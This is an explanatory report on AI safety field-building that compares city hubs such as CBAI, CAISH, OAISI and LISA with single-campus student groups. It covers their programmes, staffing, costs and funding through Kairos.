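# City AI safety hubs and single-campus student groups

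## What city hubs and campus groups are

AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The work is partly technical (training, testing and monitoring models) and partly policy, which people in the field call governance. The field is young, and much of its recruiting and early training happens outside degree courses, in clubs, short courses and fellowships that people in the field set up for newcomers. They call this field-building, and funders also call it capacity-building.

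A campus group is an AI safety club at one university, with students doing most of the organising. A city hub is an organisation with paid staff, and usually an office, that supports AI safety work across a city or several universities. Some organisations have features of both. MIT's student group has an office open 24 hours a day and takes members from outside MIT. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative has a programme manager and runs a bootcamp open to people from anywhere, but its president is a student.

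### What happens in a term

A campus group's main activity each term is usually its introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of several weeks through which the group finds most of its members. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page describes its autumn 2026 fellowship. Sections of about ten fellows and two facilitators meet weekly over dinner in the group's office for eight weeks, and fellows do no preparation between meetings. They cover the evidence that AI systems can be misaligned (can pursue aims their makers did not intend), then technical remedies, policy and careers. Anyone may apply, though MIT students get preference. Georgia Tech's group runs a shorter course. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports more than 160 applications in a year and 16 cohorts of six to eight students, who met for ninety minutes a week over six weeks.

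Experienced organisers tend to recommend doing the reading during the meeting, as MIT's group does. *AI safety university organizing*, a 2024 summary of opinion among organisers at 13 groups, includes a poll in which nine favoured this and two did not. Those in favour reasoned that many participants skim or skip reading set for home. Even so, perhaps a majority of groups assigned the reading in advance. The organisers thought a course should last about seven weeks, but with little confidence, and they offered all of these views as early guesses.

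Students who finish the course can go on to weekly paper discussions, talks by visiting researchers, socials, hackathons and weekend retreats. At MIT, full membership requires a separate application that takes about an hour, and members get desk space, computing resources and a weekly research discussion. Most clubs would struggle to provide desks by themselves, but MIT's group is supported by a city hub.

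Organisers in the 2024 poll split on whether a student club should also run research projects, with seven in favour and five against. Clubs that had tried it had mixed success at best. Many preferred to send members to outside schemes such as SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, and to spend their own time on activities that have to happen in person.

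These hubs and groups are small. In its first academic year, the University of British Columbia group had 12 people on its leadership team and about 50 participants in its programmes, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. It also held three socials that drew 30 to 50 people or more. Most campus groups have no legal status separate from their university. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors organisers through its Pathfinder programme, tells applicants that being an official university club does not count as legal status. For most of them, it arranges a fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that holds money and handles administration for groups without legal status. The group then gets a payment card with a spending cap.

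City hubs, like campus groups, run reading groups, talks and socials. Most of their other activities are longer or more expensive. They run intensive machine learning bootcamps, often in the vacations, and research fellowships, which are selective programmes lasting weeks or months in which each participant does a project under a mentor. Some hubs also provide desks for people who already work in the field.

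### How many campus groups there are

*AI safety university organizing* estimated in 2024 that campus groups had grown from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years. Many had split off from effective altruism clubs and had since become more independent of them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

No worldwide count for 2026 seems to exist. The closest figure is for the US, where Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in July. A low number helped their case for a project to seed new groups, but they also published the list of universities where they were looking for founders, which anyone can check.

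Kairos's figures give a rough idea of how many groups there are worldwide. In autumn 2025, Kairos counted 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. By autumn 2026, it reported more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 early in the programme. One group can have several organisers. At the 2025 ratio, 100 organisers would come from about 80 universities, not counting groups outside Pathfinder. The worldwide number of groups is therefore probably well above the 2024 figure of 70, but this estimate is too rough to indicate more than the direction of change.

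### A support body for several student groups: CBAI

There are far fewer city hubs than campus groups, and the organisations called hubs have little in common. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), in Massachusetts, supports student groups at more than one university. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), in England, and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) each centre on a single university but also recruit elsewhere. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared workplace.

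CBAI grew out of student organising at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022. Before that term, about 15 students from the two universities met weekly to read papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Three months later there were two large student organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team (now the AI Safety Student Team, or AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Their joint introductory fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly sections. About 60 were still attending near the end of term. Nearly all the facilitators had done AI safety research. The organisers also held two retreats for a total of 85 people, paired 20 students with research mentors and opened an office for the Harvard group.

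That took more than a dozen people each working more than ten hours a week, several of them close to full time. The MIT programmes lost many more participants than the Harvard ones, and the organisers could not tell whether the cause was the lack of an office, the later start, fewer friends taking part together or a local dislike of reading groups. They also thought they had spent too much effort on beginners, leaving students who already knew the basics with little to do.

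Four people founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) late that year. In their announcement, they listed office space, advanced programmes, research, events and internships as things the area could do better, and invited applications for the first full-time jobs. CBAI's first big project was a winter bootcamp in machine learning, with a curriculum adapted from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California.

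The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) still supports the two student groups, describing itself as their fiscal sponsor and offering them administrative help. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, paid CBAI for both groups' operating costs and, separately, for a workshop for organisers of university groups, according to its *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* grant pages. In February 2026 CBAI was looking for a part-time operations associate to help the student groups with offices, retreats, speaker events and expenses. The groups have kept their own identities and programmes. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs the technical introductory course and AISST a policy one. The groups hold a joint retreat every semester, and MAIA hosts a machine learning bootcamp with CBAI outside term.

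Since 2025 CBAI has also run its own research fellowships. *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* offered $8,000 for ten weeks, with housing, weekday meals and an office in Harvard Square that fellows shared with both student groups. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* describes a nine-week round that paid $10,000, with mentors from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and elsewhere. CBAI's job advertisement *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* set targets of running fellowships in autumn, spring and summer, doubling the cohort size and quadrupling its staff during 2026, though a growing employer has reason to sound ambitious. CBAI began as a way to support local students, but by 2026 it was describing itself to job applicants as a nonprofit research organisation that also runs fellowships.

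CBAI looks after the clubs at both Harvard and MIT. None of the other three organisations clearly does this for several universities. The arrangement may become more common, because Kairos now plans to pay regional organisers who would each serve more groups.

### Staffed groups centred on one university: CAISH and OAISI

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has features of both a student society and an employer. The Cambridge students' union directory lists its courses, paper discussions with guest researchers, socials and a six-week intensive programme, the AI Safety Fast-Track. CAISH also has salaried leaders. Early in 2025, the application form *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* put the staff at the equivalent of two full-time employees and offered roughly £45,000 to £56,000 a year for a third. In April 2026 Justin Dollman was signing notices as co-director, so the organisation had at least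 two directors.

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) belongs to Meridian, a larger Cambridge organisation, and works from its office. In July 2025, CAISH advertised for a programme manager and offered a desk in a central Cambridge building. The advertisement said the building had more than 100 researchers, technologists and founders working on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems; CAISH's own team is a small part of that group. The manager would run workshops and lectures for Cambridge students and professionals, host journal clubs and speaker events, and help manage a visiting researchers' scheme and MARS, CAISH's research fellowship.

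CAISH's geographic reach varies by programme, but its teaching is local. The *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* workshops take place in Cambridge, and the organisers expected nearly everyone to live there or in London. Londoners might get help with the fare. Students, working professionals and academics could apply, and only those who completed the introductory workshops and their assignments could move on to the in-depth ones.

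MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers) draws participants from a much wider area. It matches students and early-career researchers with experienced mentors for one week in person, followed by eight to ten weeks of part-time remote work. For the fifth round, in summer 2026, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH, 2026) invited Oxford mathematicians to choose among more than 20 projects and told them that the in-person week would be in Oxford, "Despite 'Cambridge' in our name". CAISH also sent invitations to American departments. Dollman (2026), in *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*, wrote to students at the University of Florida. CAISH's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026), sent to Purdue, gave Cambridge as the location of the in-person week. There were two possible weeks in July, which may explain the two cities. Participants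 get no wage, but CAISH pays for their flights, lodging, meals and visas for the in-person week.

CAISH serves people from many universities through individual applications. A student in Florida who joins MARS gets a mentor and a trip to England, but the program gives nothing directly to any AI safety club on that student's campus.

OAISI is organised similarly but appears to have a smaller staff. Its founders were the safety and governance team of OxAI, a broader student society for artificial intelligence, which they left in summer 2024 to start OAISI. OAISI's *About Us* page gives two aims: to support people already working on AI safety in Oxford and to bring in new ones, "primarily Oxford students". In early 2026, its *Meet OAISI's Executive Committee* page listed a president studying for a master's degree in economics, a programme manager, two committee members and an undergraduate adviser.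 The programme manager's post looks paid, but the page lists no hours or salaries, so OAISI may be a borderline case between a staffed hub and a well-organised club.

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative's weekly programme would suit either a city hub or a campus group. In 2025 it held a Monday dinner where researchers discussed new technical work, a reading group on AI control (methods for keeping a model in check even if it is untrustworthy), and Thursday evenings in the computer science department where people worked on projects over pizza. It has used desks in someone else's building, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists two small grants for access fees to a shared office in the city.

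The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) most resembles a city hub in its bootcamp, ARBOx. In this free, full-time, two-week course, participants build a small language model from scratch, learn techniques for examining its internal workings, and replicate one or two published papers. The fourth ARBOx ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026 at Trajan House in Oxford. OAISI opened it to people from outside the university and offered them accommodation. It had also planned a parallel stream for generalists, who would run projects or communicate about AI risk instead of doing research, but dropped the idea before the course began.

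### A shared workplace: LISA

LISA opened in September 2023 as an office for people who already do AI safety research in London or are training to do it full time. It is not organised around a university. In the founding announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues said its occupants included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses; and ARENA, a bootcamp in the engineering skills that safety research needs. Scholars extending their time in MATS, a mentored research programme, also worked there, as did individual researchers whose employers or universities were elsewhere.

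LISA set out to solve a problem that comes later in a career than the ones campus groups deal with, and its plan did not include student clubs. As Fox and colleagues described it, strong people were finishing programmes like MATS, or relevant doctorates, then struggling to find a job in AI safety because there were so few. Working alone made them less productive, and starting an organisation meant months of legal and administrative work. LISA offered them desks at any hour, meals, meeting rooms, talks, help with immigration and, at a later stage, fiscal sponsorship for new research organisations.

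Admission is selective. Residents mostly need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and the leaders of organisations already in the office advise on who gets in. Long-term residents pay fees that vary with their circumstances, while a limited number of short-term visitors pay nothing. A first-year student new to AI safety would have little reason to apply for a desk, but the London Initiative for Safe AI also lists hackathons, seminars and discussion groups among the events in its building.

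The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has the most formal structure of the three British organisations. It is a charitable company, registered since 14 January 2025 under the legal name *Safe AI London Ltd*. When it advertised for a chief executive early that year, it had five full-time staff and described its co-working space as its primary project. By then the office also housed LASR Labs, Pivotal Research and other training programmes, as well as people with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

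Those programmes choose and teach their own participants, so LISA hosts a good deal more than it runs. In August 2026, LASR Labs was recruiting for its winter 2027 research programme, whose participants would work full time from LISA's office.

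## The case for city hubs

The simplest argument for a city hub is that its paid staff can stay after students graduate. A student who takes a year to learn how to run a club may have only one year left to run it. An employee can keep the same mentors, suppliers and university contacts through several generations of students.

### Continuity

The 2024 summary of opinion among organisers at 13 campus groups gives this argument some support. Its compilers asked groups at 11 universities for written retrospectives and received seven. That August, about 15 organisers at a workshop voted on 21 claims about running a group and discussed eight of them. The compilers list succession as a significant challenge and give that the middle of three confidence ratings. They were more confident that a group should run a few programmes well instead of spreading its organisers over many. The organisers did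 not vote on either point. Clubs that had already collapsed had no one to send to the workshop, so the summary may make succession look easier than it is.

The founders of the University of British Columbia (UBC) group, in Vancouver, started it in their final undergraduate year and so had only months to find successors. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they write that this was hard even though they had anticipated the problem. Only one person who took the first term's introductory course wanted to help teach it in the second. They did find successors, and they advise other groups to talk individually with their keenest members early on and to have every leader write up their role before the year ends. When one founder spent the second term at a research fellowship in London, the rest of the team put one person in charge of each programme, and the group carried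 on. It had 12 leaders, so it could absorb the loss more easily than a club with three.

Other clubs seem to have fared worse. An August 2026 appeal titled "Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!" suggests that a group at the University of Pennsylvania had lapsed or come close. The appeal is listed in *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

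The founders of the UBC group chose not to register it as an official university club because of the paperwork. This meant giving up easy access to room bookings, and they struggled to find venues all year. They now advise new organisers to befriend professors, graduate students or residence managers who can book rooms for them. A hub with an office near campus would have solved the problem, but so would registering the club, for far less money.

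Staff do not always stay either. The full-time leadership job that CAISH advertised in early 2025 ran only from March to June, with a strong likelihood of renewal for the following year. Harrison, the co-director who posted the advertisement, had been doing the work for about six months. If a hub can promise its staff only a few months at a time, it may lose them as often as a club loses its students. It would still have its bank account, records and agreements with landlords and universities, which may matter more than any one employee. CBAI has supported the Harvard and MIT clubs since late 2022, long enough for nearly all the undergraduates of that time to have graduated, and both clubs are still active. But both universities have an unusual number of interested students, so the clubs might have survived without CBAI.

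Clubs also find research hard to sustain, as the mixed record of their own projects suggests. Some of the organisers surveyed in 2024 argued that a club has no advantage in teaching basic research skills unless it has highly skilled graduate students, and that undergraduates can often find a better first project elsewhere in their university. Organisers were very confident that graduate students are hard to attract. A hub can pay someone to recruit mentors every year, as CBAI and CAISH do for their fellowships. But students can benefit from this without living near a hub, since MARS, for example, is mostly remote.

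### Hours

Students also have less time than employees. As an illustration with assumed figures, a student who gives a club 10 hours a week for 30 weeks of term contributes 300 hours a year, while an employee who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks contributes 1,840. About six students would therefore contribute as many hours as one full-time employee.

Meetings and turnover reduce both totals, but they reduce the students' total more. Suppose each of the six students spends an hour and a half a week in meetings, and three of them leave each year. Each leaver spends 20 hours handing over, and each replacement needs 40 hours to learn the job. Suppose the employee spends three hours a week on meetings and reports, and a new person takes over the post every two years. Each new employee needs 120 hours to learn the job, an average of 60 hours a year.

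| Hours in a year | Six students | One employee |
|---|---|---|
| Before deductions | 1,800 | 1,840 |
| Meetings and reports | −270 | −138 |
| Turnover | −180 | −60 |
| Left for programmes | 1,350 | 1,642 |

Each student now supplies 225 useful hours, so it takes a little over seven students to match the employee. If every student left after one year, it would take between eight and nine. These corrections are fairly small, and a club can make them smaller. For example, the leaders at UBC stopped inviting the whole team to every weekly meeting, which freed time for the volunteers and made the meetings more productive.

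The timing of the hours matters more than the total. During term, six students supply 60 hours a week and the employee only 40, so the students have more time for weekly dinners, reading groups and introductory courses. They are also usually unpaid. The employee's advantage is an extra 640 hours over the other 16 working weeks, when the students are assumed to do nothing for the club. Hubs hold bootcamps and summer fellowships in those weeks.

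UBC's attempt at a technical course shows how hard it is to fit intensive work into term. Fifteen students met on Thursday evenings from five to nine for seven weeks, 28 hours in all, to work through the curriculum of ARENA, the engineering bootcamp based at LISA. Attendance held up well, but they got only halfway through the preparatory chapter. Their instructor, a doctoral student, thought they arrived tired from a day of lectures and would have learned more in eight hours at a weekend. A two-week full-time course, like OAISI's ARBOx, allows about 80 hours. In the 2024 poll, organisers voted six to two for running such training as a few long sessions instead of short weekly ones. But they also voted, by five to three and a half, against the claim that bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running in a campus group.

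### Sharing costs between campuses

A hub can do some jobs once for several clubs, so that each club doesn't have to do them separately. The clearest example is a series of residential workshops in Essex, a small town north-east of Boston, for Harvard and MIT students. According to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) advertisement for a *Workshops and Events Lead*, there are five workshops each academic year, each with about 40 participants and 10 guests. CBAI wants to increase this to eight workshops. The guests come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, research organisations such as Redwood Research, and nearby universities.

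Five joint workshops provide about 200 participant places and 50 guest places a year. If the two clubs each held five workshops of their own, for 20 students each, it would take ten events to provide the same 200 places. Organisers would have to book a venue ten times, plan ten programmes and, to keep ten guests at each event, persuade researchers to give up 100 weekends in total instead of 50. Meals and beds would cost about the same per person either way. Joint workshops therefore mainly save planning work and senior researchers' time, and the researchers' time is probably harder to replace. One employee handles the venue, logistics, invitations and feedback for the joint series, and chooses participants together with the two clubs.

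Meeting researchers in person may be worth this effort. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 essay by a Coefficient Giving staff member, includes accounts of how people came to work on AI safety. A commenter on the essay noticed that personal encouragement often played a part, and that it often came at workshops and other in-person events. These accounts cannot show how many people attended similar events and did not go on to work on AI safety.

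Clubs can share other work without a hub. At UBC, facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning sessions for a policy group that drew about five people. Five clubs doing this separately would spend 10 to 20 hours a week on much the same task. But the founders have since published their session plans, and they built their technical course on the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, so any club can use both.

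Pooling can also go too far. The organisers surveyed in 2024 were very confident that a university's character affects which programmes work there. Presenting a club as exclusive, for example, may attract students on one campus and put them off on another. Such differences probably don't matter for a weekend workshop, but an introductory course that a hub designed for five campuses might suit some of them badly. Distance also limits pooling, since few pairs of universities with active clubs are as close as Harvard and MIT, which are about two miles apart.

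### Shared space for people outside the universities

*There should be more AI safety hubs* bases its case mostly on people who have already left university. It defines a hub as a co-working space devoted to building AI safety in its city. New organisations, independent researchers, remote employees and student groups could work there, and the hub would coordinate local events. According to the post, most of the field's talent is in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington. It names seven North American cities that have many technology workers but no hub: Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal.

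The argument starts with mid-career people who cannot easily move. Many AI safety jobs require or strongly favour moving to one of the main cities. New graduates can often do this, but an engineer with children at school and a partner with a job may be unable to, however convinced she is that the work matters. With a hub nearby, she could meet people in the field and perhaps find an employer without moving. A would-be founder who cannot move could start an organisation among colleagues who take the idea seriously, and that organisation would then create local jobs. Much of the argument depends on this last step, because office space alone does not create jobs. The post gives no estimate of how many people turn down AI safety work because they cannot move.

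The case for hubs is easier to make for remote workers, who already have jobs. A shared office offers them company, seminars and fewer distractions than home. The benefit to each is smaller, but it does not depend on new employers appearing.

The UBC founders describe how the lack of a local community can discourage students from a career in AI safety. At the first and last sessions of their technical course, participants anonymously rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5. The rise is small enough that dropouts alone could explain it. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, but one founder had expected more, given how many students had shown interest. He suggests several possible reasons, including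 that UBC has few interested faculty and western Canada has no significant AI safety organisation, so a career in the field may not seem attainable.

A hub in Vancouver might have helped with that. But Atlanta is also on the list of cities without a hub, and Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that a campus group there placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. Although they call it an outlier year, a strong club can evidently connect its members to employers elsewhere.

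*There should be more AI safety hubs* also argues that spreading the field out would reduce groupthink. People in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area already have different priorities, and according to the post, the resulting debate has improved the work on both sides. That is plausible, but the British community is large and has its own employers and funders. A new office with 20 desks, whose users mostly work remotely for Californian organisations, may not develop a distinct outlook.

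On the other hand, the field may gain from concentration, because researchers in the same city meet by chance, change jobs easily and hear about unfinished work. The field may lose if a hub in Denver keeps someone there who would otherwise have moved to London, but it loses nothing if the hub's users could never have moved. The post acknowledges this objection without settling it. The objection applies only to hubs in new places, since LISA makes London's concentration more useful. Arguments for LISA therefore do little to support an office in Denver, and may even count against one.

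A new office also needs enough people to use it, but the local community may never grow without a hub. siao si, a commenter on the EA Forum, guessed that an office for effective altruists could be useful in a city with about 20 regular users and about 100 people interested enough to attend some events. The guess wasn't based on a study, and an AI safety office might need more or fewer people. To limit costs, organisers could hold events first, count who comes, and rent a few desks in somebody else's building before taking a lease. Asking people in advance costs even less. The EA Forum index lists a March 2025 post titled "Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?" A commenter on *There should be more AI safety hubs* thought that a hub in Boston was long overdue, but that Seattle should wait until it had more momentum.

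The post concedes that hubs are expensive but adds that money is not generally what holds AI safety back. Even if that is true of the field, a particular office may still struggle for funding. Mox, a San Francisco community space that described itself as the largest of its kind in the city, was publicly raising funds in March 2026.

The founders' time may be a more serious concern, because someone able to set up a good hub could do other valuable things. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many of the people whom organisations such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would do more good by founding or joining organisations that bring others into the field. The main reason is that one person who brings in several capable researchers contributes more than one additional researcher would. The essay also cites surveys by its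 author's team and conversations with people in the field, who often traced their careers to earlier programmes of this kind. The author works for a funder of such programmes, and so has seen a good deal of evidence but also has a stake in the conclusion. The argument applies to every sort of field-building, so someone persuaded by it could just as well start an online course or advise campus groups.

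### Sending founders to new cities

One proposal, AI Safety Hub Free Agency, would have experienced founders start several hubs each. The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, who posts as CalEA, published the plan on 27 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Field building* index. Someone who has already built an organisation would spend three to six months in a city without a hub. This "free agent" would arrive with a budget and a written guide to founding a hub, and would do most of the setup work. A local partner, paid a competitive local salary, would own the project from the start and run it after the free agent moved on. The free agent would then check in every week or two from abroad.

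The plan suggests cities well outside the usual list and describes Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta in most detail. CalEA also counts seven European Union countries without an AI safety community and considers Estonia and Romania the best prospects. It reasons that existing schemes wait for local founders to apply, and that many countries have capable people who will not apply or who lack the money or passport to move to Britain or the United States. In the first year, CalEA aims to start at least four hubs, each with at least 10 fellowship graduates and at least 10 regulars at its events. It also wants at least five people from each city to go on to further fellowships or jobs in the field.

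None of these targets involves an office, so a hub could look much like a campus group open to a whole city. It would be cheaper than the co-working spaces in *There should be more AI safety hubs*, but would lack some of the benefits claimed for them. The timetable is also optimistic. CalEA expects each founder to start three or four hubs a year, but considers about six months the best length of stay, which allows only two.

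The only commenter on the proposal was sceptical, arguing that creating a hub takes local knowledge and networks, and that existing support programmes could simply expand to give new groups a veteran's advice and resources. Those programmes now have the means to grow, since Kairos announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million. The plan partly addresses the need for local knowledge and networks by giving ownership to a local partner. Whether expanding existing programmes would work as well depends on how much a founder adds by being there in person. CalEA argues that remote support helps only people who have already decided to start something, and that many need a push.

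CalEA cites two precedents. The founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub came from elsewhere and worked with a local contact, and CalEA, also an outsider, started the Lisbon hub after noticing that Portugal had nothing similar. Interest in Lisbon was considerable once people had somewhere to go. Both cases show that an outsider can start a hub. They provide less evidence about whether it lasts after the outsider leaves, and the Lisbon hub had not yet run its first fellowship when the proposal appeared.

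## The case for campus groups

A student who starts a campus group already knows much of what an outside founder would have to learn. She knows which newsletters her department reads and which professor might lend a seminar room, and she sees potential members in class every week. A city hub can reach the same students, but it would probably do so through someone like her.

Department mailing lists may be the most valuable of these channels. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Georgia Tech's organisers rate lists for particular subjects and degree levels as the best return on their outreach, ahead of campus screens and word of mouth. The UBC founders report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that department newsletters also worked best for them. Their launch event drew more than 50 people, although it had only four organisers and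 uncertain funding. Three attendees offered to volunteer, and two of them had joined the core team by the end of the year.

A club can also find people before they settle on a career. Georgia Tech's organisers recommended in 2025 that clubs focus on first-year undergraduates and graduate students. First-years are often undecided and can help run the club for several years, while many graduate students could move into AI safety just by changing their research topic.

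### Georgia Tech in 2025–26

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, in Atlanta, has published unusually detailed figures for its introductory fellowship, which now has technical and policy tracks.

| Term and track | Applications | Accepted | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 28 | 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 5 | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 50 | 18 |
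| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 11 | 10 |

That makes 359 applications and about 169 places, although someone who applied twice may be counted twice. Graduate students took 72 places and undergraduates 70, so this club, at least, has managed to attract graduate students, which other organisers reported finding difficult. It accepted a third of applicants in autumn and more than three-quarters in spring. The organisers think they missed several great applicants in autumn because they had too few places, and they advise other clubs to run extra cohorts whenever enough promising people apply.

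Policy cohorts finished at about 85% of their starting size and technical cohorts at about 50%. If those rates held for everyone accepted, about 100 people completed the course. Some fellows stopped doing the reading, while others were extremely engaged. The organisers think discussions work best with five or six people, so they would now start a technical cohort with 10 to 12 and a policy cohort with six to eight.

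The 2024–25 fellowship was purely technical and had room for roughly 100 to 130 people. The technical track took about 126 in 2025–26, so most of the growth in places came from the policy track. In 2024–25, the organisers estimated that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, but that more than 90% of engaged members and organisers had been fellows.

By summer 2026 the club had 50 to 100 active members. At least 15 had found paid fellowships or full-time jobs, at research programmes such as MATS, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Many members also joined SPAR projects. Some of those placed had joined the club in earlier years, so 15 out of the 169 people accepted is not a success rate. The year was also an outlier, so other clubs should not plan on similar results.

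The university has become more helpful. In 2024–25 the organisers found no professors who were actively interested in AI safety. A tabletop exercise about advanced AI was one of the few things that drew senior faculty, though some thought its premises ridiculous. The following year, the organisers met individually with about eight professors they had not worked with before, which led to several research projects, including one with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. At least six faculty members also promised verbally to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing approved the idea. The club also got a dedicated conference room for free, whereas a hub would normally have to rent one.

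### What the organisers credit

Khire and colleagues advise other clubs to look for the strongest people in the introductory course and give them a large share of the experienced organisers' time. They look for people who have done something impressive in their own field, reason clearly about uncertain questions and do what they say they will. Organisers then refer these people to fellowships, send them to workshops and tell them they would make good organisers.

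Almost everyone in the club who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, expressed an interest in AI safety early on. The organisers see this as a reason to choose people early. It also makes the club's contribution harder to judge, since people who arrive interested are the most likely to have entered the field without it.

The organisers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative call individual meetings a club's most underused tool. Together they have about four a week with newcomers, or about 120 over a 30-week year. Parv Mahajan, a co-author of both retrospectives, came to a dinner and became an organiser within about a week. He later completed the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Another member first met the organisers to talk about his research. He now has an extension at MATS and is starting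 an organisation. The organisers chose these success stories and don't report how many of the other meetings led nowhere.

They also think reliability matters more than most clubs realise. Students considering AI safety are comparing it with prestigious employers, and may lose interest if the QR code on the poster fails or the food never arrives. At Georgia Tech, newer organisers handle most of the logistics, so the research lead doesn't spend evenings on expense spreadsheets. Prospective organisers do a two-week trial, in which the team sees how quickly they answer messages and finish tasks. Volunteers can evidently learn these habits, which one might expect of paid staff.

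### Research and self-study

The club has had much less success in helping people do research after the introductory course. Organisers suggested projects, sorted people into teams and mentored the teams themselves. They expect something publishable from only two of the six projects, and both took far longer than planned. Participants and organisers said they lacked time, and joining was so easy that it did little to filter out people who wouldn't finish. The organisers then asked people to pick mentors from SPAR's project list, propose follow-up ideas and work on them for a week or two, but nobody continued independently afterwards.

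UBC had a similar experience. Its organisers offered an optional project during reading break. A few people expressed interest, but nobody did one. Two people came to a later mini-hackathon, held the week before final exams.

Georgia Tech's self-study groups did worse still. They worked through the ARENA engineering curriculum, with mentoring on request. Eight people joined when the groups began in March 2025, and most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. About 40 people eventually took part, but only two still work with the club. Some of the others may have used what they learned elsewhere, but the organisers concluded that such a demanding curriculum cannot work with so little contact. They closed the groups and now hold self-contained workshops of two to three hours, including one on AI security that drew 22 fellows.

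An organiser from the University of Chicago, commenting on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, argued for persisting with research. He said that first-year students with no experience have little chance of getting into SPAR, and that a club that gives them a first project can help them qualify for an AI safety job about a year sooner. At Chicago, experienced organisers act as research managers, and outside mentors need to give only a little time. Georgia Tech's organisers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them for research had no previous exposure to research. They would rather help people publish their first AI safety work. The two clubs may attract different students.

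Sending members to outside programmes avoids most of these problems, but places are getting harder to win. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. If all clubs rely on SPAR, most of their members won't get a place and will need something else to do.

### Serving the rest of Atlanta

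The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative does part of a city hub's work, because Atlanta has no larger AI safety organisation. About 27 places in its 2025–26 fellowships went to non-students. It held eight speaker events that year. The spring events had a median attendance of about 45 in person and 10 online. The organisers thought some of the talks were too technical for this audience and now want speakers who explain why AI safety matters.

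The club is also active outside the city. In February 2025 members went to Washington to show congressional staff how to get past an AI model's safeguards, and about a dozen members later helped answer two federal requests for comment on AI policy. In 2025–26 the club took promising members to Washington and to a conference on AI control in Berkeley.

An engineer in Atlanta can therefore take a course, hear researchers speak and meet others with the same interest without a city hub. The club doesn't offer her a permanent desk or employ anyone who could help her start an organisation. It also depends on students wanting to keep serving people outside their university, which is demanding for volunteers who also have exams.

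### Remote support for student organisers

Clubs without a hub nearby can get some of the same help remotely, mainly from Kairos. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) presented it as the new home for SPAR and for a mentoring scheme that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support* records an $886,285 grant from Open Philanthropy the same month for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy also handed Kairos its funding for most student AI safety groups, explaining that organisers had benefited from more active support and that Kairos was better placed to give it. Kairos merged the funding and mentoring into Pathfinder.

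Kairos gives each new group $500 to start, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organisers draft with their mentor. Some graduate students also receive a stipend. The mentor has usually run a university group for at least a year. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, mentor and organiser talk for an hour a week for three weeks and less often after that, so an organiser may get only six or seven hours of individual advice in a semester. Kairos also offers workshops, an online community and a library of dozens of articles on running a group. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without the mentoring.

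Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from September 2026, credits Pathfinder with helping the worldwide network grow from a few dozen groups to nearly 100, and gives a budget of $9.5 million over two years. Shared equally among 100 groups, that would be $47,500 a year each, less than half the lowest base salary Kairos was offering its own new staff, $105,000. Actual budgets must vary widely, and some of the money may pay for workshops and mentors. An earlier Kairos advertisement, from autumn 2025, also put the network at nearly 100 groups, so growth may have slowed, or Kairos may have reused the sentence.

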